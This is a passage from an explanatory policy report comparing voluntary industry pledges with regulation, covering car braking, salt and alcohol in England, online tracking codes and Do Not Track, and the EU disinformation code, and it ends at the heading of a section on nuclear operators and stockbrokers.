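The number of crashes the pledge itself prevented is much less certain. In 2016 IIHS predicted that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries over three years, and it later raised the totals to 42,000 and 20,000 by 2025. The original 28,000 is only about 0.5% of the rear-end crashes Americans would have in three years, partly because new cars replace old ones slowly. That prediction also relies on NHTSA's estimate that a compulsory rule could not have taken effect before 2025. A rule took far longer, which makes the pledge look better unless the pledge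 itself contributed to the delay. NHTSA proposed a rule only in 2023, after Congress ordered one in 2021.

### The stricter rule of 2024

NHTSA's rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a car ahead at up to 62 mph, and to avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated that each year the rule would save at least 362 lives, prevent about 24,000 injuries, and cost $354 million, or a little over $20 a vehicle. The cost is low partly because companies had already installed most of the equipment. NHTSA expected 95% of vehicles to need only better software.

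Most of the industry still opposed the rule. Its trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called NHTSA's refusal to change the rule much "a disastrous decision" and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the Trump administration reviewed the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency argued that the technology had progressed more slowly than expected, and that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding crashes at high speed and in poor light. It had been more optimistic in 2024, noting that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid both cars and pedestrian dummies in its tests. Advocates for Highway and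 Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the proposal.

### Why companies kept one promise and broke the other

The threat of a law does not explain the difference. The Commission had threatened the European companies in writing, and they missed their target anyway. The companies that signed the American pledge kept it, although they had less to fear, since NHTSA thought a rule would take until 2025.

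Cost probably mattered more. A manufacturer could add sensors and software to a car without changing what kind of car it was. To cut CO2, it had to redesign engines or sell fewer heavy, powerful cars, just as more people wanted them. Automatic braking also earned a company better safety ratings and protected the buyer. Buyers of lower-emission cars saved on fuel, but most of the climate benefit went to other people.

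The two pledges differed in cost, reward and design, so we can't tell from comparing them how much company-level targets contributed. But the record of the slowest companies in the American pledge suggests that these targets mattered. General Motors and Porsche had the same access to the technology as Toyota and could win the same ratings, yet both were still far short of the target a year before the deadline. Under a collective target, they could have stopped there, because the 20 companies together might have come close to 95% without them, and no table would have had to name the companies that fell short.

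## Food and alcohol companies in England: the Public Health Responsibility Deal

The food and alcohol companies that joined England's Public Health Responsibility Deal in 2011 chose their promises from a list their industries had helped to write, whereas every car maker that signed the American braking pledge had to reach the same figure. The food and alcohol companies also reported on their own progress. Evaluators at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine found that the companies would probably have done most of what they promised without the Deal. Another study linked the Deal to thousands of extra cases of heart disease and stroke, but it relies on an assumption that nobody can check.

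### Salt targets before the Deal

In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), an independent public body, set out to cut the average person's salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. In 2006 it published targets for 85 types of food. It kept a databank of salt levels in products, measured the public's intake through urine surveys, and ran a campaign urging people to eat less salt. Between 2004 and 2011 salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and by 25% in sweet biscuits, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*, a comparison of British and Australian salt programmes.

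These targets were also voluntary, but the FSA set them and published the results, and ministers repeatedly threatened to make them compulsory if companies did badly. The events of 2011 therefore allow a comparison between strong and weak pressure on companies, but not between a law and a pledge.

### What changed in 2011

The Deal covered food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, said that working with business would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", a claim quoted in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*. Organisations accepted broad commitments, such as fostering "a culture of responsible drinking", then picked from about 40 specific pledges. They sent the Department of Health a plan and a yearly progress report.

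*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) brought together the findings of the London School's evaluation. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the Deal, and 11 of the 15 on its alcohol network. No external body audited the progress reports, and there was no penalty for breaking a pledge.

Companies at first kept to the FSA's existing salt targets for 2012. Accounts differ on who set the later targets. Some researchers say the industry did, but the government published a further set in 2014. The bigger change was that the FSA no longer ran the programme and companies faced no threat of compulsion under the Deal.

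### An estimate of the harm

Laverty and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how this change affected people's health. They used surveys in which adults collected their urine for 24 hours, a reliable way to measure sodium intake because about 93% of the sodium people eat leaves the body in urine. They analysed the data as an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in the years before a policy with the trend in the years after it.

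Between 2003 and 2010, men's daily salt intake fell by an average of 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12 grams. From 2011 to 2014, the yearly fall slowed to 0.11 grams for men and 0.07 grams for women, according to FoodNavigator's *UK's voluntary salt-reduction programme linked to thousands of heart disease, stroke* (2019). After seven years at the slower rate, men would be eating about 0.6 grams more salt a day than if the earlier trend had continued, and women about 0.35 grams more.

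The researchers then put both trends into a computer model of the English population. In the model, extra salt raises blood pressure, which leads to more heart disease and strokes, typically after five years. Extra salt also causes stomach cancer directly, after about eight years. The slower decline produced around 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. If it continued, there would be another 26,000 and 3,800 cases, respectively, by 2025. The total cost in healthcare and lost work would exceed £1 billion.

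The middle half of the model's results ranged from 6,700 to 13,000 extra cases of heart disease and stroke up to 2018. The central estimate for deaths from those diseases was 710 extra, but the middle half of results ranged from 510 fewer deaths to 2,300 more. The study is therefore weak evidence that the Deal had caused extra deaths by then.

### Why the Deal may not be to blame

The estimate assumes that salt intake would have kept falling in a straight line without the Deal, to 5.8 grams a day by 2025, which is below the 6-gram goal that England has never reached. Companies probably made the easiest cuts first, so a gradual slowdown was likely under any policy. When the researchers assumed such a slowdown, their estimate of extra heart disease and stroke up to 2018 fell from 9,900 cases to 6,100. Alun Hughes, a professor at University College London, called the straight-line assumption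 plausible but "impossible to verify" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*.

The decline may also have stopped before the Deal began. *National Diet and Nutrition Survey* (Ashford, Jones and colleagues, 2020) analysed the official urine surveys for Public Health England, a government agency. Typical salt intake was 8.1 grams a day in 2005/06, 7.5 in 2008/09, 7.7 in 2011/12, 7.2 in 2014 and 7.5 in 2018/19. The only statistically significant drop between consecutive surveys was the first, and there was no overall trend in the following ten years.

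The main analysis by Laverty and colleagues included only two surveys from 2011 onwards, so chance variation in either could have changed the later trend considerably. A check using smaller surveys gave similar results. But the simple averages published by Public Health England show the opposite pattern, with a fall from 8.8 grams in 2005/06 to 8.5 in 2011 and then a faster fall to 8.0 in 2014.

Other things changed at about the same time. For example, the FSA's public campaign ended in 2009. Tom Sanders, a nutrition professor who has consulted for a food company, told the Science Media Centre that salt reduction had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. He also doubted the link between salt and stomach cancer.

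Some errors would make the Deal look better than it was. Companies probably went ahead with recipe changes they had planned under the FSA, and these would count in the Deal's favour. The model also assumed that intake would keep falling slowly after 2014, but the fall did not continue.

Evidence from food diaries is more favourable to the companies. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* (Gressier, Sassi and Frost, 2021) found that the sodium in a given weight of food and drink fell by 17% between 2008/09 and 2016/17. Recipe changes accounted for about three-quarters of the fall. Some of those changes may predate the Deal, and participants were not specifically asked about salt added at the table. Urine tests are a better measure of how much salt people ate, and they show no lasting fall after 2008/09. The evidence that the Deal failed to speed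 up progress on salt is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it slowed it.

### How much would have happened anyway

The London School's evaluators used organisations' plans and progress reports to judge whether each action was already under way when the organisation signed up. Of the actions on food, 37% clearly were and another 37% possibly were. The Deal might have prompted the remaining 26%, compared with 15% of actions on physical activity, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work.

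These shares are uncertain. If none of the "possibly" group was already under way, the Deal could have prompted up to 63% of the food actions. It could also have prompted far fewer than 26%, because the evaluators said only that it might have encouraged the actions in that 26%. The shares also count actions, not effects, so a supermarket that reduces the salt in all its bread may count the same as one that prints a leaflet.

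Participants' accounts support the general finding. One told the evaluators that "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering". Suppose a bakery has already decided to cut the salt in its bread by 10% next year. If it then signs a pledge to do so, makes the cut and reports it, it has complied and its customers eat less salt, but the pledge has added nothing. In the earlier condition for keeping a pledge, C is zero because the bakery would have paid for the change anyway, so it will keep the promise even if nobody checks.

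This seems to have happened with salt. By 2013, 46% of the food industry's salt pledges included recipe changes, but according to Laverty and colleagues, the evaluation concluded that the Deal had prompted none of them.

The progress reports were often too vague to show what a company had achieved. LSHTM's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response*, a press release on the alcohol findings, says that 92% of signatories filed a report in 2013 and 75% in 2014. The reports mostly described activities without measuring them, and about 15% of those filed in 2014 were identical to the previous year's. The evaluation is also limited, because companies may have done more than they reported and the evaluators had no comparison group or measurements from before the Deal.

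Business interviewees complained that firms that stayed out of the deal were free riding, and some food companies said publicly that they would prefer regulation because it would bind their competitors too.

### The alcohol pledges

Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, took part in early talks on alcohol but refused to sign. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected to the drinks industry's conflicts of interest, the weakness of the proposed measures, and the lack of clear consequences for companies that broke their promises.

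Companies mostly pledged to give drinkers information. For instance, they promised that by December 2013 more than 80% of products on shelves would carry labels showing alcohol content, official drinking guidelines and a warning about drinking in pregnancy. That promise was easy to check, but the evaluators' reviews of earlier research found that information alone does little to change how much people drink. The pledges did not include higher prices, although there is much stronger evidence that these reduce drinking.

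A company could meet even a precise pledge without changing its drink, by selling it in a smaller can. Eight companies promised to stop making or selling fizzy drinks with more than four units of alcohol in a single-serve can, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Dead on Arrival*. A unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol, so a 9% lager exceeds the limit in a 500-millilitre can, which contains 4.5 units, but meets it in a 440-millilitre can, which contains 3.96.

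Companies also promised to remove a billion units of alcohol a year from the market by the end of 2015, mainly by selling weaker drinks. People in Britain had been drinking less since the mid-2000s, so a fall in units sold would not show that the pledge had caused it. The evaluators assessed 432 planned activities on alcohol, and if the Deal prompted 11% of them, it prompted fewer than 50.

The Deal did not replace any existing law on alcohol, but the government considered a new one while the Deal was running. In March 2012 ministers announced a minimum price per unit of alcohol, which would have made the cheapest drinks more expensive. According to a BMJ blog post, they put the plan on hold after heavy lobbying by alcohol producers, and attention turned to the Deal instead. Companies had signed up a year before the announcement, so they did not offer the pledges to stop this law. The pledges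 may still have made it easier for ministers to drop the plan, though lobbying alone could explain the decision.

### The case for the Deal

Lansley argued that businesses could reach people in ways that government could not. This was a reasonable hope, since a supermarket can change what millions eat by changing its own-brand recipes, without waiting for Parliament. The approach also had some support outside industry. When companies made further alcohol pledges in 2014, the head of Addaction, an addiction treatment charity, welcomed them in the government's announcement, *New responsibility deal alcohol pledges published*.

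The Food and Drink Federation, which represents manufacturers, defended its record after the salt study came out. It told FoodNavigator that its members' products contributed 14% less salt to the average shopping basket than four years earlier. It also pointed to an 11% fall in adults' salt intake between 2005/06 and 2014. The first figure supports the evidence from food diaries that companies kept changing recipes, but it does not show that the Deal caused them to.

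The second figure includes more than five years before the Deal existed. When Ashford and colleagues added the 2018/19 survey, the estimated fall since 2005/06 shrank to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant.

### The tax on sugary drinks

The government used a law for sugar in soft drinks. It announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016, and the levy took effect in April 2018, which gave companies two years to change their recipes. Manufacturers and importers initially paid 24p a litre on drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams. A company selling 50 million litres a year of a drink with 10 grams would owe £12 million a year, but it would owe nothing if it cut the sugar to 4.9 grams.

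*Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) compared drinks that the levy could cover with exempt fruit juices and milk drinks. By February 2019, the share of potentially taxable drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar was about 34 percentage points lower than earlier trends predicted. The evidence that the levy led to changes that would not have happened anyway is much better than the equivalent evidence for the Deal, because the researchers had several years of data on individual products and a comparison group. The study did not measure whether people became healthier.

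The levy also cut sugar by far more than a voluntary programme did in the same years. The government asked food companies to cut sugar in products such as biscuits, yoghurts and breakfast cereals by 20% by 2020. Its 2022 progress report found a cut of 3.5% since 2015, compared with 46% for drinks covered by the levy. Part of the gap exists because drinks are easier to change. A manufacturer can replace the sugar in a fizzy drink with sweeteners, but sugar also gives a biscuit its bulk and texture.

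Salt has no such simple substitute, so a salt tax might achieve less than the levy did. Britain has not tried one. Its salt policy still consists of voluntary targets, which now cover 108 food categories, according to *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*, a study published in January 2026.

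## Online platforms: tracking, privacy and disinformation

No outsider audited food companies' promises under England's Responsibility Deal, but American online advertising companies offered an independent check on theirs in 2000, when the FTC was asking Congress for a privacy law. Congress did not pass one, and by late 2002 only two companies still had to follow the industry's code. In 2012 advertisers promised to honour the Do Not Track browser setting, but the effort to set a standard for it failed. Some American states have since required companies to honour a similar setting. In the European Union, platforms dropped many of their commitments under a voluntary code on disinformation a few months before the EU attached the code to a law in July 2025.

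### The advertising networks' code

In the late 1990s, companies such as DoubleClick placed advertisements on many unrelated websites, though few people knew these companies existed. Each company stored a cookie, a small text file with an identifying number, on each visitor's computer so it could recognise that computer on every site that carried its advertisements. Someone who looked at golf bags on one site and searched for Hawaii on another might later see an advertisement for golf holidays in Hawaii.

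At an FTC workshop on the practice in November 1999, the leading companies announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). They then negotiated a code with officials. Privacy groups had no part in the talks until seven senators complained. Some of the groups saw a mock-up only eight days before the code's release in July 2000, according to *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), a report for the World Privacy Forum, which campaigns on privacy.

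Under the code, websites would tell visitors about the tracking and how to opt out of it. A network would need a person's consent before adding a name to browsing records it had collected anonymously. It would not use identifiable data about sensitive medical or financial matters to build profiles. An independent organisation would monitor the companies. If no independent monitoring programme was available within six months, the companies would submit to outside audits and publish the results.

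The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) called the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) code "a solid self-regulatory scheme" but still asked Congress for a law. NAI members accounted for over 90% of the network advertising industry, measured by revenue and advertisements served. The FTC argued that only a law could bind the rest of the industry, new companies and members that dropped out. The law it proposed would have treated companies as compliant if they followed an approved code, and the FTC expected the NAI's code to qualify.

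Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented. He said that the majority could not identify the advertisers in the remaining 10%, and he feared that recommending a law anyway would discourage industries from regulating themselves. The second objection is serious if firms make pledges mainly to avoid legislation.

The threat faded the next year. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws". His *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (Muris, 2001) gave several reasons. Banks had just sent out a "blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices" under a 1999 law. An advisory committee had failed to agree on how companies should secure data or let people see it. A law limited to the internet would ignore the larger amount of data companies collected offline, and nobody had good figures for its costs and benefits. Muris instead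 planned to increase the FTC's privacy resources by half and make companies keep their published promises.

He could point to some progress without a law. The share of websites with a privacy notice had risen from 2% in 1998 to 62% in 2000, while the FTC was pressing companies to post them. But a notice only tells people what a company does with their data, and a company that posts one may still do a great deal with it.

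### Members left, then came back

Dixon reconstructed the NAI's membership from archived copies of its website. Associate members did not have to follow the code.

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
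| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |

Dixon blamed the collapse on weaker political pressure, but the dot-com crash was probably a major cause. Many internet advertising companies closed or merged in 2001. Some of the 12 members in 2000 also shared an owner. NetGravity was a division of DoubleClick, for example, and five others belonged to CMGI.

Associate membership is better evidence that companies were avoiding the code. The advertising network 24/7 survived the crash but was only an associate member in 2002 and 2003, which kept it connected to the NAI without binding it to the rules. It became a full member again in 2004. The NAI seems to have abolished the associate category in 2007. That year, the FTC scheduled another workshop on tracking, and several companies joined the NAI or said they would. Even then, an industry expert estimated that only about 10 of at least 50 companies offering this kind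 of advertising were full members.

### An opt-out that often failed

The code's main protection was an opt-out cookie. A person who did not want tracking had to visit the NAI's website, tick a box for each company and download a cookie that signalled the company to stop. The World Privacy Forum tried this on several combinations of computer and browser, and on some standard ones more than half the opt-outs failed. These tests were not a representative sample, and Dixon said the results varied too much to give a single failure rate. The NAI acknowledged that people often asked for help opting out, but said its staff solved the vast majority of these problems.

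Users who cleared all their cookies also deleted a successful opt-out. About 30% of American users cleared their cookies in a given month, and the people most worried about tracking were likely to delete their opt-outs this way. Websites had also begun to use other kinds of stored file, such as "Flash cookies", that could identify a computer after its owner had deleted the ordinary cookies. The code had not changed since 2000 and did not cover these files. Dixon did not know whether any NAI member used them.

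The NAI estimated that its opt-out page received about a million visits in 2006. It did not publish how many visitors succeeded in opting out or how long their opt-outs lasted, so outsiders could not tell how many people the code protected.

TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, handled complaints about the NAI. In March 2002 it reported 30, all about opt-out cookies. From January 2003 it published only the number it had resolved, and from 2005 it no longer said what they were about. It reported 72 disputes in November 2005 and 66 in December. After August 2006 it stopped mentioning the NAI in its reports. TRUSTe was an associate member of the NAI in 2005. Dixon found no public evidence that TRUSTe had ever carried out the audits the code required.

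The World Privacy Forum wanted stronger regulation, but anyone can verify the membership lists and complaint figures it used. These show that the independent check weakened over time and that no one made the industry restore it. The breach that mattered most was tracking people who had opted out, but the lists and figures don't show how often members did this.

### How a broken promise can become illegal

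Muris's alternative to a new law relied on the FTC's existing power to stop deceptive business practices. No general federal law required a company to limit its tracking, but a company that told customers it would not track them, and then did, could be deceiving them. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable in four steps:

1. The company publishes a specific promise, for example in its privacy policy or by stating that it follows an industry code.
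2. It does something different, in a way that would matter to its customers.
3. The FTC charges it with deception. For a first offence the agency usually cannot impose a fine, so most cases end in a settlement, in which the company agrees to an order against further misrepresentations.
4. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek a financial penalty in court.

Google settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises when it launched a social network, Google Buzz. The resulting order, issued in October 2011, barred Google from misrepresenting how much control people had over their data or whether it followed outside privacy programmes, including industry codes.

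At the time, Google was telling users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need to opt out of its advertising cookie. Safari blocked such cookies by default, and Google said that leaving this setting alone "effectively accomplishes the same thing". But Google was using an exception in Safari's rules to place a temporary cookie, which allowed its other advertising cookies through. The FTC charged Google with violating the 2011 order, and in August 2012 the company agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for breaking an FTC order, without admitting the violation. A federal court approved the settlement in November over the objections of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, according to the FTC.

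The complaint also cited Google's claim that it belonged to the NAI and followed its code, which required members to disclose how they collected data. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, this charge depended on the Buzz order. The order barred Google from misrepresenting its compliance with the code, and Google had done so by failing to describe the Safari tracking. Facebook had accepted a similar term in its settlement. A voluntary code that the NAI had barely enforced in its early years now had legal force against two of the largest companies on the internet.

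This legal force was narrow. An article published by Consumer Watchdog said the Safari workaround might not have led to a case on its own. Google could be charged because it had also told users that Safari would block the cookie. A company that tracked the same people in the same way without saying anything about it would have been much harder to charge.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to "respect your privacy" attracts customers and is almost impossible to break. Some Canadian chemical companies had also hesitated in 1979 because they feared being held to a promise. Companies can also withdraw a promise before they stop keeping it. The FTC has limited this for data they already hold. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, for applying a new privacy policy to information collected under the old one. But a company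 can usually change its terms for data it collects in future, as long as it tells people.

The penalty may also be too small. The FTC's chairman said that companies that broke orders would pay "many times what it would have cost to comply". The FTC did not publish an estimate of what Google had earned from the tracking, so his claim is hard to test. Google's revenue in 2012 was about $50 billion, so its $22.5 million penalty equaled roughly four hours of revenue. Facebook agreed to a far larger penalty of $5 billion in 2019 for violating an FTC order. Someone also has to notice the breach. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, noticed Google's because he had the technical skill to see which cookies Safari was accepting.

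The FTC has relied on this power in many privacy cases and in its 2026 inquiry into AI companies.

### Do Not Track

By 2009 the threat of legislation had returned. The NAI updated its code in December 2008, and the FTC published new guidelines for self-regulation two months later. *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*, a commentary by the digital rights group CDT, quoted Commissioner Jon Leibowitz's warning that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked.

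Privacy advocates wanted something simpler than opt-out cookies. With Do Not Track, a person would change one browser setting, and the browser would send a short signal with every request to a website. The signal would not block anything, so it would work only if the company receiving it chose to obey. Companies and advocates had not agreed on what obeying meant.

On 23 February 2012 the Obama administration announced that companies delivering nearly 90% of behavioural advertisements, including Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft and AOL, had committed to use Do Not Track technology. The White House's *Plan to Protect Privacy in the Internet Age* called this an "FTC-enforceable commitment". The administration also wanted a privacy law, so the companies still had some reason to fear one.

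The industry's version of the promise was weaker. In *White House, DOC AND FTC Commend DAA’S Self-Regulatory Program* (2012), the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of trade associations that included the NAI, said it would "immediately begin work" on adding browser-based choices to its existing programme. The DAA expected to have the mechanism in place within nine months. But its lawyer called the name "Do Not Track" a misnomer because the mechanism would stop only some data collection, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Digital Advertising Alliance Supports Browser-Based Choice Mechanism* (2012).

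The two sides soon disagreed about what the DAA had promised. Microsoft decided to switch Do Not Track on by default in the next version of Internet Explorer. On 1 June 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (2012) objected that it had agreed to honour settings that let people make their own choice while allowing data to "benefit consumers and the economy". In October it announced that members did not have to obey signals that browsers sent automatically. Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* reported that the organisations enforcing the DAA's rules would not punish companies for ignoring such signals.

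The objection had some merit, because a default setting is weak evidence of what a particular person wants. It also protected the industry's revenue. Suppose an advertising network earns $500 million a year from targeted advertisements and would earn half as much from untargeted ones. If 2% of people turn on Do Not Track, honouring it costs the network $5 million. If a popular browser sends the signal by default and the share rises to 30%, the cost is $75 million. This makes C, in the earlier condition for keeping a pledge, 15 times larger. The DAA could avoid that cost by saying that the promise had never covered default signals.

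The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, was meanwhile trying to get advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates to agree on a definition. In July 2013 its working group rejected a proposal from the DAA. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explained that under the proposal, companies would have had to limit whether or how long they kept the addresses of the pages a person visited. They could still have recorded that the person seemed "interested in travel". Advertisers thought this removed the most sensitive information, but many privacy advocates still considered it tracking.

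The DAA left the group that September. Mastria (2013), writing on its behalf, said that after "more than two years of good-faith effort" the DAA no longer believed the group could produce a workable standard and would convene its own forum instead. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 (W3C, *Tracking Protection Working Group*). The group's final document, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, said that too few companies had adopted the signal to justify taking the standard further. Apple removed the setting from Safari in February 2019. By then, trackers could use the setting to help tell browsers apart.

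An article from the University of Oxford (2020) cautioned against blaming only advertisers, because many news sites and other publishers depend on advertising revenue. Privacy advocates had also rejected a compromise that would have given people somewhat more privacy than they got. But the DAA was mostly responsible for the failure of its own promise, since, without waiting for the W3C, it could have honoured signals that people had chosen to send.

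The FTC never enforced the commitment that the White House had described as enforceable. The DAA had promised to begin work, and it did. Its members would have been much more exposed to enforcement if each had publicly stated that it would stop collecting data from any browser that sent the signal.

### The same signal, with a law behind it

The idea survived as Global Privacy Control (GPC). GPC is also a simple signal that a browser sends to every website, but it asks the site not to sell or share the person's data or use it to target advertisements elsewhere, according to *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026). State privacy laws already give people these rights. Legislators had decided what the signal should mean, which the W3C's working group had been unable to do.

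More than half of the 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws require or recommend that companies respect opt-out signals such as Global Privacy Control (GPC), according to Gilbert (2026), in *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control*. California has enforced its requirement since 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle charges that included ignoring GPC. A California law will also require browser makers to offer the setting from January 2027. The Markup expected this to help people in other states too (*Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse*, 2025).

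Compliance is still poor. Rijo reports that an audit of 7,634 websites in March 2026 found that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. Some of these cases may have been legal, since the duties vary between states and some uses of data are exempt, but the finding suggests that legal force alone has not made the signal work. MediaPost's *Many Businesses 'Selectively Ignore' Universal Opt-Outs, Senator Wyden Says* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden complained in August 2026 that many businesses ignore the signal when a person's internet address appears to be outside a state that requires it. A Californian visiting another state could therefore lose the protection.

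A regulator can now punish a company that never promised anything, which was not possible under Do Not Track. California's privacy agency announced a group of enforcement actions in November 2026, according to Cookie Gate's compliance guide, *GPC Signal Handling*.

### Europe's code on disinformation

In April 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms to write a code on disinformation, and said it might propose regulation if the results were poor. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the code that autumn, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. It defined disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that people spread for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. Much of this is legal, so the platforms were mostly promising to do things the law did not require.

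The code had 15 commitments, and each company chose which to accept. The commitments included cutting off advertising revenue to sites that spread disinformation, labelling political advertisements, removing fake accounts and helping researchers. Before anyone signed the code, an advisory board of media organisations, fact-checkers and academics said that it had "no measurable objectives" and no means of enforcement, and so was "by no means self-regulation".

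In its September 2020 assessment, the Commission reached a similar but milder conclusion. It thought that the code had made the platforms more open about their policies, but that they had applied it unevenly across countries, lacked common definitions, and had not released enough data for outsiders to judge the results. That December it proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how platforms handle illegal content and other risks.

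A much longer code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The largest platforms had to report every six months, with figures for individual countries. They could still choose which commitments to accept.

Twitter's (now X's) first report under the new code, in early 2023, contained much less data than the other large platforms' reports. The company left the code in May. Elon Musk, who had bought it the previous October, preferred Community Notes, a feature that lets users write and rate corrections to posts. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for digital policy, responded that leaving would not exempt the company from the DSA, which would apply to it from August.

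### How well the platforms kept it

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network reported in January 2024 that most large platforms were not keeping their promises to work with fact-checkers and show people the fact-checkers' findings. The network's members had an interest in the result, since platforms pay some of them for this work. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, compared the platforms' reports for the first half of 2024 with other evidence, including a survey of experts. It also found that the companies' actions on fact-checking, media education and access to data often fell well short of their commitments.

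These reviews measured compliance. A pilot study by the company TrustLab, published in September 2023 as part of the code's own monitoring, came closer to measuring harm. TrustLab searched six platforms for false or misleading posts in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and collected more than 6,000 posts. Such posts were easiest to find on Twitter. This fits the idea that the code helped, but Twitter had left the code only a few months earlier, and a single round of measurement cannot show whether the platforms that stayed had improved.

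### Commitments dropped before the code gained legal weight

The Commission had long planned to make the code part of the DSA's enforcement system. In January 2025, shortly before the Commission approved the change, the companies updated their lists of commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group in Berlin, compared the new lists with those of 2022 and found that the large platforms had dropped about 31% of the measures they had accepted. Fact-checking was among the areas cut most.

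In a letter to the Commission that Axios reported that month, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that building fact-checks into search results and YouTube videos "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services". He said Google's existing moderation worked, and pointed to newer tools such as a YouTube feature that let some users add notes to videos. Google would withdraw from all the fact-checking commitments before the code came under the DSA. It had never fully put them into practice, so the withdrawal probably changed its published promises more than its products.

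Some platforms may have withdrawn for innocent reasons. Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU because of a new law, so it had little need for rules about labelling such advertisements. But the timing suggests that legal risk mattered too. Platforms that dropped a commitment in January 2025 faced some criticism, but outside auditors would soon check any commitments they kept.

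The change took effect on 1 July 2025. The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce certain risks to society, including harm to elections and public debate. They must pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the law. The audits now also cover a platform's commitments under the code. The Commission uses the code as a benchmark for judging whether a platform has done enough about disinformation.

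Signing is still voluntary, and the Commission cannot fine a platform merely for breaking the code. It would have to show that the platform had failed in its legal duty to reduce risks, and a broken commitment would be evidence of that. A platform outside the code has the same duty but must show compliance in some other way. The first audits to cover nearly a full year under this arrangement are for periods ending in mid-2026. The EU's code for general-purpose AI is also a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with a law.

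X's experience suggests that the law mattered more than the voluntary code. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. It found that X's paid blue check marks misled users about who was behind an account, that X's advertising archive was inadequate, and that X had obstructed researchers' access to data. The code had also covered advertising transparency and research access, but X still had those duties after leaving it because the DSA imposed them directly.

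### The free-speech objection

Critics say this arrangement lets governments restrict speech they could not easily ban. A law against false statements about vaccines or elections would have to pass parliament and survive a challenge in court. If officials instead encourage platforms to sign a code, and treat it as evidence of compliance with a law that carries large fines, platforms have a reason to suppress legal posts to be safe. Someone whose post reaches fewer people as a result may never find out, and it is hard to sue a government over a company's decision.

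Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee made a version of this argument in July 2025, adding that global platforms tend to apply European rules to Americans too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained in January of European laws "institutionalizing censorship" when he ended the company's US fact-checking programme. In December the US government barred Breton, who had left office, and four campaigners from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

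The code's defenders reply that most of it deals with fake accounts, advertising revenue, labels and data for researchers, not the removal of opinions, and that a fact-check adds information to a post. The DSA also requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and lets users appeal. These are good answers for most of the code, but they are weaker for measures that make posts harder to find because a fact-checker has called them misleading. Fact-checkers make mistakes, and some political claims are hard to classify as true or false.

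The objection affects how such a code should be written. The parts on advertising archives and researchers' access to data are the easiest to audit, and they don't require anyone to decide what is true. A commitment to reduce the spread of misleading posts is harder to audit and more dangerous to enforce.

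## Industry bodies that can punish: nuclear operators and US stockbrokers

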